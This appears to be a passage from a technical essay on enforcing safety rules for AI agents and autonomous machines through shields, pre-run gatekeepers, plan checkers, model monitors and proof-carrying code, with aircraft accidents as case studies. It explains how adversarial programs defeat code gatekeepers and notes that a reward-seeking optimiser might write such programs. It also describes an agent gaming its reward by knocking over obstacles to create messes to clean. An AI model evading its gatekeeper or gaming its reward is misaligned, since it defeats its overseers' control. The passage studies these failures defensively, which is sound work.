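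A shield with a model of its world can do better on some "eventually" rules, because it can steer the agent towards the required event, as the shields of Anand and colleagues do. For secrets, *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes a different remedy, which is to rewrite the program before it runs. If a file's existence must stay secret, a rewriter can alter the program so that every directory listing omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't need to determine which programs would have leaked the secret, which no algorithm can do in general.

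### Clearing a program before it runs

Monitors find violations while a program is running. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor may therefore have to undo a half-finished computation, whereas a check before the run finds the problem when there is nothing to undo. However, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that sorting programs into safe and unsafe in advance is impossible in general.

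In the paper's setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit. It has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each rulebook can cover infinitely many programs, but every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, if a program opens a safe it was forbidden to open, the certificate can be the number of steps it takes to do so. The checker runs the program for that many steps to confirm that the safe is opened.

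Pérez-Acle considers three rules and asks whether a rulebook could certify every violation, or every case of compliance, without ever being wrong.

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
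| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes |

The proof for the safe uses programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program p that runs M on w internally and opens the safe if M ever finishes. Then

$$p \text{ is safe} \iff M \text{ runs forever on } w$$

Suppose some rulebook had a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. To find out whether M ever finishes, we could run M and at the same time search for a certificate that p is safe. Either M would finish or we would find the certificate, so we would always get an answer. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so no such rulebook can exist.

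Some of these puzzles are open problems. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of a few lines could check the even numbers one by one and open the safe if it finds an exception. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test we could practically run, but certifying that it will never open the safe would require proving the conjecture.

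The other two rules are harder to enforce because even a violation can't always be confirmed. If one report has stopped after three lines and the other has continued, the program may have leaked the secret, or the first report may just be slow. Likewise, no finite wait proves that a customer will never get an answer.

Adding more rules can't make a rulebook certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. So the program searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook misses. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code. We could add it by hand, but the same construction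 would then produce another missed program.

### Time limits and ordinary programs

If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can answer every question about what a program will do by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. No check can always be right and always be much faster than that, because a program can run the check on its own code and then do the opposite of what the check predicts. If the check finishes early enough for the program to do this within T steps, its verdict on that program is wrong.

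Pérez-Acle built such adversaries for eight gatekeepers and tried budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full budget was right every time. The other seven, which included one that simulated half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong about their own adversaries at every budget. Real computers have finite memory, which makes their behaviour decidable in principle, but this helps little in practice because even a machine with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states.

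Ordinary programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. Among the longest unsafe programs, a test of the first 8 steps missed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. For confidentiality, up to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, failed however long the test ran. These programs published the same endless report for both memos but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other at any cut-off.

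Random instructions are a poor stand-in for the code an AI agent writes, so these percentages don't transfer to deployed systems. They do suggest that accidents of this kind are less of a concern than programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. A capable optimiser might write such a program if getting past the gatekeeper would earn it reward.

### A list that is good enough

The gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let P be the set of permitted programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit because users need them. It is enough to have a set A with

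$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

and a procedure that always determines whether a program is in A. The gatekeeper then admits everything it must and nothing it must refuse. If it may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, certificates for the members of A are sufficient. The Linux kernel has a verifier that works like this for small extension programs, known as eBPF programs. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

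How many safe machines are excluded depends on the list. Pérez-Acle measured this for small machines with a fixed number of states, using a very crude list that admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere. The list never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, because larger machines more often contain a forbidden operation that they never reach.

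The theorem doesn't show that any particular agent is unsafe or that no particular program can be proved safe. People often prove properties of individual programs, and designers can write programs that make such proofs easier. The theorem also doesn't apply to a shield that blocks the opening of the safe at runtime, because the shield can prevent the action without predicting it. The shields in the previous section also have finite environment models, for which algorithms can compute exact answers. "Open the safe" is a single well-defined operation, and Pérez-Acle says it isn't a model of harm, so even a gatekeeper with perfect certificates would depend on someone having picked the right operation to forbid.

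In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to a broader claim by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that computability theory rules out containing a superintelligent machine. Earlier arguments relied on Rice's theorem, a general result about which properties of programs are undecidable. Fox finds that the theorem doesn't, in general, make it impossible to decide whether a machine has traits such as being contained or moral. This objection doesn't apply to the puzzle argument, which constructs its programs directly and doesn't use Rice's theorem. But the puzzle argument covers only visible operations, and extending it to "moral" would require a definition that nobody has.

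### What explicit semantics contributes

A shield can treat the agent inside it as a black box, as long as someone has specified what the states and actions mean. The tank's shield keeps the level below 100 litres whether the valve's controller is a neural network, a readable planner or a random number generator. Making the agent explicit therefore adds nothing to the guarantee when a shield enforces safety properties at runtime.

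It does make it possible to check a whole plan before the first action. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, illustrate this with a robot hand and two blocks, a and b, on a table. The domain description lists what each action requires and what it changes:

| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x from the table | The hand is empty, x is on the table and nothing is on x | The hand holds x, and x is off the table |
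| Put x down on y | The hand holds x, nothing is on y, and x and y are different blocks | x is on y, y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty |

The plan "pick up a, put a down on b" passes because the starting state meets the requirements of the first action and the result meets those of the next. A plan that begins with "put a down on b" fails because the hand is empty. Hill and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal proof that a program can check, and the checked plan can then run as code on a robot. The check doesn't depend on trusting the planner, which matters because nobody had fully verified any mainstream planner when they wrote.

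A checker that reads the complete plan can also check some "eventually" rules. Ray's monitor couldn't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" because it had to allow or block the payment before the later steps were available. With the complete plan, a checker can look for the confirmation. The confirmation may still fail when the plan runs, perhaps because a server is down, so a monitor is still needed. *Soteria* (2026) combines plan checking with a monitor for agents based on language models. It checks a plan against rules such as "look up whether the customer has already flown before cancelling the ticket", and the monitor then blocks any call that breaks a rule. After a block, the agent can use the checked plan to recover.

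In *Soteria*, a neural language model proposes the plan, so the plan has to be explicit but the planner doesn't. The checker needs a description of what each step does, but not of why the model proposed it. However, many users state their tasks in ordinary language, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that translating these tasks into formal terms introduces errors. A checker can therefore approve a plan that is correct for the formal task but not for the one the user intended.

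### Giving up expressiveness

If plans may be arbitrary programs, Pérez-Acle's theorem applies to the checker. Designers can avoid this by choosing a language in which the troublesome plans either can't be written or are easy to reject. For example, a checker can treat both branches of every "if" as possible. It then rejects "if the puzzle has a solution, open the safe" without solving the puzzle, because one branch opens the safe. It also rejects the plan when the puzzle has no solution, even though the safe would stay closed.

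*SPA* (2026) uses a small language of this sort for assistants that handle private data. A plan can read, extract, branch, repeat, act and report. Each step carries labels that record how confidential its data is and how far the agent can trust it, and a checker follows the labels through the plan without running it. This gives some protection for secrets, which no halting monitor could provide exactly. The tradeoff is that the language excludes arbitrary computation in a plan's conditions and in the arguments it passes to tools. It can easily express a plan that reads a customer's messages and reports on them, but not one that needs a new algorithm partway through, unless someone supplies the algorithm as a separate tool and describes what it does.

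The language of the rules needs similar limits. Ray showed that if rules can use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules would ever forbid anything. An engineer could then write a rule that never applies, and no tool could reliably detect it. The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and there are some restrictions on how rules compare them. Spending caps and usage quotas fit within those restrictions.

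### Attaching a proof to the code

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, allows rules to be written in a richer language by requiring the programmer to supply a proof that the program obeys the rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. Schneider notes that a program with a valid proof needs no runtime monitor for that rule, and that a compiler can produce the proof automatically for certain rules.

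Today a computer runs nearly any software it receives. Russell proposes hardware that refuses to run software without a proof of safety. The hardware would check the proof itself, so no central authority would need to approve software. He also proposes that software with such a proof refuse to run on hardware that doesn't check for one, which would give people a reason to switch to hardware that does.

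In Pérez-Acle's terms, such hardware runs exactly the programs that come with certificates, so it rejects infinitely many safe ones. Whoever wrote the Goldbach program would have to prove the conjecture or write a different program. This requirement is tolerable for most engineering, and increasingly so as proofs become easier to produce. It is harder to meet for a neural network, because its designers usually can't explain why it will never choose a forbidden action. They could instead put a shield around the network and prove that the shield blocks the action whatever the network outputs, which doesn't require understanding how the network works.

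An explicit agent therefore lets designers check more kinds of rules, but it also requires them to specify more. Suppose the description of the blocks omits the fact that y is no longer clear once x is on it. The checker will then approve a plan that puts a on b and later puts a third block in the same place. The proof will be valid for the world as described, but a robot that follows the plan will knock over the stack.

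## What the guarantee assumes about the world and the sensors

The proof behind a shield, like the proof for the block-stacking plan, covers only the world that its designers described.

The cart at (4, 3) is four cells from the wall and moving at speed 3. This state is in the safe region because full braking stops the cart one cell short of the wall. If the brakes fail for one turn, the cart keeps its speed, reaches (1, 3) and crashes on the next move, even though the brakes are working again. The algorithm made no mistake, but its model assumes that braking always lowers the speed by one.

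### Three ways to be wrong about a cart

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, state what has to hold for the proof to carry over. Let ψ be the software that translates a real situation s into the terms of the model, such as a distance and a speed. Let plant(ψ(s), a) be the set of results that the model allows after action a. Then every real step from s to s′ must satisfy

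$$\psi(s') \in \text{plant}(\psi(s), a)$$

The model must allow every result that actually happens, but it may also allow results that never happen, as the model of the slippery track does.

The brake failure is an error in the dynamics: the variables are the right ones, but the model is wrong about how they change.

A missing variable causes a different problem. Suppose a loaded cart needs two turns to lose one unit of speed, but the model records only distance and speed, not the load. The state (4, 3) then stands for both an empty cart that can stop in time and a loaded one that can't, and no single braking rate is correct for both. A missing object is worse. If someone is standing on the track in front of the wall, the distance to the wall and the speed still change exactly as the model predicts. The condition above holds at every step until the cart hits the person, even if the rule forbids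 hitting anything.

A sensor error can also give a predicate the wrong value. Say the cart is at (6, 3) but its sensor reports a distance of 7. The shield permits holding speed, because (7, 3) leads to (4, 3), which is safe. The cart actually arrives at (3, 3), from which every action ends in a crash. If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than one cell, they can subtract one from each reading and restore the guarantee, which now depends on that bound.

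### Adding the failure to the model

Making brake failure one of the imaginary opponent's moves would not solve the problem, because the opponent would then disable the brakes on every turn, as it does with unreliable sensors, and no moving cart would be safe. The shield would keep a stationary cart where it is and could not permit any action for a moving one.

A milder model allows at most one brake failure. The failure is worst on the first turn of braking, when it adds v cells to the stopping distance, so the cart is safe exactly when v(v + 1)/2 is less than d. At speed 3 the cart now needs seven cells instead of four. The model also needs a new variable that records whether the failure has happened. This is a reasonable compromise, but a second failure would break the guarantee, just as one failure did in the original model.

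Someone has to decide which harmful events are too unlikely to include in the model. The guarantee doesn't cover an event that is left out, but including one slows the machine down every day, even if it never happens.

### Testing the model while the machine runs

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, keep the model fixed and check at runtime whether the real system still matches it. They describe a car and its controller in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. They then use a theorem prover to prove that the car stays safe, and a tool extracts two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor acts as a shield, accepting or rejecting each proposed action. The model monitor checks each new state against the model's equations. For example, if a car at position p and speed v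 accelerates at rate A for t seconds, its new speed should be v + At and its new position p + vt + At²/2.

As long as the comparison succeeds, the learning agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. When it fails, the agent may choose any action, because a list of safe actions computed from a wrong model is unreliable and may exclude the action that would get the agent out of danger. The proof no longer applies at that point, since it covers only environments that the model describes accurately. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state directly.

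The monitor helps more when a fault develops slowly. If the cart's brakes wear out gradually, the monitor detects the change while there is still room to stop. If they fail at (4, 3), the predicted next state is (2, 2) but the measured one is (1, 3). The monitor reports this mismatch one move before the crash, when no action can help. It never reports the person on the track, because the equations for distance and speed remain correct.

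Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the policy learned with the monitors did not crash from any of about 12,850 starting positions, while an ordinary learned policy crashed from 10,492. But the monitored car held a steady distance from only 473 of the starting positions. From the rest, it braked too often and lost the car in front. The researchers then made the simulation depart from the model by randomly moving the cars two units closer together, with a probability of 5%. The monitored policies now crashed from between three and seven starting positions, depending on the length of training, and the ordinary ones from more than 10,500. This large difference is an experimental result for one kind of disturbance, which the theorem does not cover.

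They also tried rewarding the agent, after a mismatch, for returning to states that the model describes. With disturbances at 50%, this reduced the number of crashing positions from 41 to 34. At 5%, the number fell from three to two, which could easily be chance.

### A learned eye for a proved controller

In those experiments the simulator supplied the exact positions of the cars, but a real robot has to work from images. Hunt and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to find the objects that matter for safety and passed their positions to a controller monitor that had been proved correct. They needed only one picture of each object and one background, which a program combined into training images with the objects in different places and rotations. The agent learned from the full image. Whenever it proposed an unsafe action, the system substituted a safe one chosen at random.

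The proof allows for imprecise vision. Suppose the measured distance to an obstacle is wrong by at most ε. An agent moving at speed v, which accelerates at rate a for T seconds and can afterwards brake at rate B, may do so only if

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B} < d - \epsilon$$

where d is the measured distance. The left side is the distance covered while accelerating plus the distance needed to stop afterwards, and ε comes off the available room. Hunt and colleagues compared this design with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on four simple simulated tasks. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

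| Task | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, with monitor | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Follow another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The last task has the same flaw as the cleaning robot that dumps dirt. Hitting an obstacle removes it and leaves new messes, and the agent is rewarded for each mess it cleans up. The monitor prevents this without changing the reward. It needs to recognise only the obstacles, not the messes, so the designers have fewer predicates to get right than if they had to describe the whole task.

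Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild. That seems fair for simple graphics, but for a camera in traffic the bound on ε is a very strong assumption, because it has to hold for every object in every image. A detector that misses a cyclist reports no position at all, rather than one that is slightly wrong. The theorem shows that the positions reported by the detector are safe, and only the assumption about ε connects those positions to the real ones. The system also has no model monitor, so it wouldn't detect errors in the equations of motion.

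### Keeping track of every possible state

Sensors can be accurate and still not reveal the whole state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) computes shields for this case. The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far. After each action, it updates the list to include every state the action could have led to, then removes those inconsistent with the next observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent could still stay safe whichever of the listed states is the real one.

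Suppose a cart is moving at speed 3 and its blurry sensor shows only that the wall is six or seven cells away. Holding speed is safe from seven cells but not from six, so the shield blocks that action. After braking to speed 2, the cart is four or five cells from the wall, and a clearer reading may show which.

Designers have to list every transition that can happen, but they don't need to supply probabilities. For rules that only forbid things, they may include extra transitions as a precaution. However, a shield that enforces only such rules can reach a point where it blocks every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the agent can still reach its goal, which keeps it out of dead ends. This stronger requirement needs an exact list of transitions.

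The experiments tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal while a moving robot hides from view. An unshielded agent violated the rules in an average of 3,153 of its 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded agent never did. An agent given the list of possible states but no shield was still unsafe. Switching the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations in the rest of training, while phasing it out led to 27. In the hide-and-seek task, the shield at one point blocked two of the agent's moves because each might have led to a collision, and the agent used its scanner to narrow down the possible states.

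This approach can represent a faulty sensor if its model includes the fault. Suppose the blurry sensor reports "seven or eight" when the true distance is six, and the model doesn't include that error. The real state is then removed from the list of possible states. The shield permits holding speed because that is safe from every state still on the list, and the cart can no longer avoid the wall. But if the model allows any reading in any state, observations never rule out a state and the list only grows.

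### Shields that adjust to what they find

A fixed model has to cover the worst conditions the machine might meet, even when conditions are good. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argued that safety proofs should also cover cases where nobody has a single correct model at design time. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this by leaving some of the model's parameters unspecified and estimating them during operation.

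One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. When its controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield works with bounds on both. If the strongest braking command is B, the train will certainly brake at a rate of at least

$$b = \underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lower bound on θ and $\bar{\varphi}$ the upper bound on φ. Stopping from speed v takes at most v²/2b. Suppose B is 1 and the shield initially knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1. Then b is 0.7, and a train moving at speed 3 needs about 6.4 units of track. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the one on φ to 0.02, it needs about 4.8. The train may then run faster, and the proof remains valid because it was done for all values of the bounds in advance.

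The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designers set a total allowance ε for this chance of error, and each estimate uses part of it. The train then stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. An agent can learn when to use its allowance, and even to act in ways that produce informative measurements. But it must not see the measured values before deciding which ones to use, so Feng and colleagues built the system to withhold them. Otherwise the agent could pick the readings that happen to make the brakes look strong, and the shield would loosen its restrictions based on a biased sample.

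In four case studies, no shielded agent crashed, and agents with adjustable bounds did better than agents with fixed ones. The guarantee still requires θ and φ to stay constant, the relationship to be linear and the noise to have the stated distribution. Brakes that fail for one turn violate the requirement that θ and φ stay constant. If the agent starts afresh on each run, the allowance ε also applies to each run separately, so with ε at 0.001 there is no guarantee across a thousand training runs, because their combined bound is 1.

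In other cases, the machine's movements can be predicted but the locations of obstacles are unknown. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot exploring an unknown area, where each newly discovered obstacle adds a rule. Computing a new shield each time may take too long, and preparing one for every combination of 100 possible obstacles would take 2¹⁰⁰ shields. They instead prepare 100 shields, one per obstacle, and combine those that apply. The combined shield starts with the actions that all the relevant shields allow. Some of these actions can lead to a state where the shields have no allowed action in common, so the algorithm removes them and repeats the check until it finds no more. The preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing from scratch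 was up to five times slower.

The shield treats every area as an obstacle until the robot has seen it. The cart must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If the first unseen cell is always six cells ahead, the cart can never choose speed 3, because that requires seven. The robot never collided in the experiments, as the construction guarantees, but the guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move, that the sensors detect everything within range, and that someone has listed every possible rule beforehand.

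A more ambitious idea is to learn the whole model from experience. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points to recent methods that learn a simplified model of the environment and an estimate of its error. A verifier can then analyse the simplified model, and the error estimate indicates how far to trust the result. Delgrange says current estimates tend to be overly conservative and often assume that the agent will keep visiting the same places as before.

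That assumption fails when the agent improves. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut with a higher expected reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. Suppose one training trip in a hundred went through the shortcut and the model is wrong only there. Its average error is only 1%, but once the robot switches to the shortcut, the model is wrong on every trip. Optimising against a learned model can therefore lead an agent to the places where the model is least reliable. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected data there. This is a research agenda, not yet a working system.

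Learning is further along for monitors that only give warnings. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents methods that provably converge to an ideal monitor, and in its experiments they were more accurate and more cautious than monitors learned without a model. However, convergence requires enough data, and data on rare dangers takes the longest to collect.

### When the protection causes the harm

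A false reading can lead an automatic protection to take a dangerous action, as well as to permit one. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. Too high an angle can cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

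MCAS resembled a shield in that it had a predicate, "the angle of attack is too high", and an action that it took whenever a sensor reading made the predicate true. It wasn't a shield in the strict sense, because nobody computed it from a model by solving a game. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left sensor disagreed with the right one by about 21 degrees from the takeoff roll until the end of the recording. At one point the left read 18 degrees and the right −3. A workshop had miscalibrated the left sensor while refurbishing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and MCAS relied on a single sensor.

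After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in just over five minutes. The pilots kept trimming it back up, but as long as the sensor was wrong, each correction allowed MCAS to activate again. Then the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim corrections were too small. The aircraft dived while he pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force.

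The safety assessment also modeled the pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. KNKT adds that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS. So the designers had misjudged the pilots, who were part of the system's environment, as well as trusting a bad sensor. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and flew to their destination by hand.

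MCAS wasn't the only cause of the Lion Air crash. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, according to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). Just over four months after that crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) again describes an angle-of-attack reading that became erroneous shortly after takeoff. The bureau's final report gives MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. Flightradar24 notes that the American and French investigators, unusually, published separate comments on it.

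Designers of shields have to ask what each intervention would do if the predicate that triggers it were false. A cart that brakes for a wall that isn't there loses some time, but wrongly pushing an aircraft's nose down near the ground is far more dangerous. A proof that the rule is never violated doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the predicate is correct.

### Which errors a reader could find

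Explicit models help most when the assumed dynamics are wrong. Engineers can check the cart's braking rate and the drone's wind by measuring them, and a model monitor can keep checking the braking rate while the cart runs.

Missing variables are harder to catch. A reviewer who sees only distance and speed listed may well ask about the load, and a model monitor can detect that a loaded cart brakes too slowly. But the list doesn't show what its author failed to consider, and some omissions, like the person on the track, don't affect any listed variable until it is too late.

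A precise description of the predicate "the angle of attack is too high" shows which sensor decides it, and a reader may object to relying on only one. But the description doesn't show whether that sensor is accurate or 21 degrees off. Someone has to test the sensor or compare it with another to find out, and if the two disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

The 737 MAX had a second sensor, and its certified design included a warning for the pilots when the two disagreed. But the software displayed this warning only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air hadn't chosen. The software didn't meet an explicit requirement, which is the kind of error formal methods are good at finding. According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the American regulator noticed the error before the aircraft entered service.

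## How hand-written rules go wrong even when perfectly enforced

If the environment model is exact, every sensor reads correctly, and the shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, the agent will always obey its rule. Any harm it still does comes from a flaw in the rule.

### Five errors in a drone's rules

The delivery drone can illustrate the main kinds of error.

| Error | Rule | Result |
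|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Never collide with a building or another aircraft | The drone may drop a parcel on a pedestrian |
| Too broad | Never come within ten metres of a person | The drone can't hand a parcel to a customer |
| A proxy in place of the thing meant | Never fly over a school on a weekday (to keep away from children) | The drone may fly over the park where the school is holding its sports day |
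| Silence about inaction | Any list of things the drone must never do | The drone may stay on the ground with medicine that a patient needs |
| Conflict | Never land away from a pad, and never fly on a nearly empty battery | A drone with a nearly empty battery far from a pad can neither land nor fly on |

A rule is too narrow if it permits behaviour that the owner would consider harmful, and too broad if it forbids behaviour that the owner wouldn't. A rule based on a proxy usually has both errors, because it forbids whatever matches the proxy. The school rule, for example, permits the flight over the sports day and also makes the drone detour around an empty building on a public holiday.

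Inaction is hard to rule out with safety properties, because a drone that never takes off does nothing they forbid. The owner could add a deadline, such as "no medicine waits more than an hour". This is still a safety property, but the shield can enforce it only if the drone can always deliver within the hour, in any wind. If a storm makes flying dangerous for two hours, the deadline conflicts with the rule against collisions.

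Conflicts can also be hard to notice. Say a full battery holds 12 units, flying one cell uses 1 unit in calm air and 2 against a strong wind, and the battery must never fall below 2 units in flight. The wind may turn against the drone in both directions, so a trip to a customer n cells away can use 4n units. The shield permits the trip only if

$$12 - 4n \ge 2$$

which limits deliveries to two cells from the pad. The drone never breaks a rule, and customers three cells away never get a parcel. If the drone is already three cells out with 6 units left when the shield starts, no action is sure to comply, so the fallback action must be either to land in a field or to use up the reserve.

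A computer can find such conflicts without knowing what the owner wanted, as the realizability check did for the robot with two rules. But a rule that is too narrow or relies on a poor proxy can still be consistent, and then no calculation on the rule alone will reveal the flaw.

### An aircraft that was not yet "on the ground"

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) sets out the conditions under which the software allowed the aircraft to brake.

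Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 has spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Either could bring down an aircraft that is still flying, so the software enables them only on the ground. The designers had to define "on the ground" in terms of things that the aircraft could measure. They used the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels:

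$$\text{spoilers} \iff \text{selected} \wedge \big((c_L \wedge c_R) \vee (w_L > 72 \wedge w_R > 72)\big)$$

$$\text{reversers} \iff \text{selected} \wedge c_L \wedge c_R$$

Here $c_L$ means that the left leg is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg, and $w_L$ is the speed of the left wheels in knots. $c_R$ and $w_R$ are defined the same way for the right. The conditions give the following results for different landings.

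| Landing | Spoilers | Reversers |
|---|---|---|
| Enough weight on both legs | Available | Available |
| Too little weight on one leg, but the wheels on both sides turning fast | Available | Locked |
| Too little weight on one leg, and wheels sliding on water without turning fast enough | Locked | Locked |

Flight 2904 landed in heavy rain. The crew had heard reports of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual advised. They also had a tailwind well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots. They banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Four seconds later the pilots selected full reverse thrust, but it didn't engage because the wings still carried so much of the aircraft's weight at that speed that the left landing gear leg didn't compress.

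The left landing gear registered ground contact nine seconds after the right, and in that time the aircraft travelled another 755 metres down the runway. Within five more seconds the spoilers were out, the reversers were at full power and the wheel brakes were working. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres beyond it. The commission calculated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented the crash.

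The commission noted worn tread on three tyres but found the aircraft serviceable. The software had followed its specification, because the left leg really was uncompressed. The designers had used "enough weight on both legs" as a proxy for "on the ground", but in a fast, banked landing on a wet runway, an aircraft can be on the ground without enough weight on both legs. The condition was also circular. Spoilers help to put an aircraft's weight on its wheels, and these spoilers stayed in because there was too little weight on the wheels. On a dry runway, the alternative condition, wheel speed, could have triggered them.

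The same rule was also too broad, since it blocked braking that the crew urgently needed and took no account of the harm that not braking could do. The commission noted that the crew could not override the lock in an emergency and recommended that the manufacturer consider adding an override. But the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the design as something that affected their actions.

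The A320's strict definition of "landed" delayed its braking, but a looser definition can make software register a landing too early. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists an example, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, whose landing engine shut down too early because the software misinterpreted the signs of a landing. Letting pilots override the rule is also risky, because a crew that wrongly believes it has landed could use the override in the air.

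### How often the specification is at fault

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors of this kind in spacecraft. The paper examined 87 safety-related software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. When the software did the wrong thing, or failed to do something it should have, the main cause was that engineers hadn't recognised or understood a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type involved a missing requirement. Errors that didn't affect safety more often arose later, in the design phase.

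Thresholds were a particular danger. Errors in conditions were nearly always wrong values or limits, and 73% of them were safety-related. A shield's rules use the same kind of value, such as the drone's ten metres.

Prokop studied a broader sample of 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. In 40% of them, the software had no code for the situation it met, because nobody had anticipated the circumstances or a requirement was missing. Only 16% came from traditional programming errors, and none came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. One incident involved F-22 fighters crossing the international date line in 2007. Prokop asks whether engineers should have written a requirement covering the date line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem.

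These percentages are rough because Prokop judged in hindsight whether extra code would have helped, and missing code is usually obvious after an accident. The accident reports can also be incomplete. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, found that investigators of several spacecraft accidents implicated the software but never examined how it was developed.

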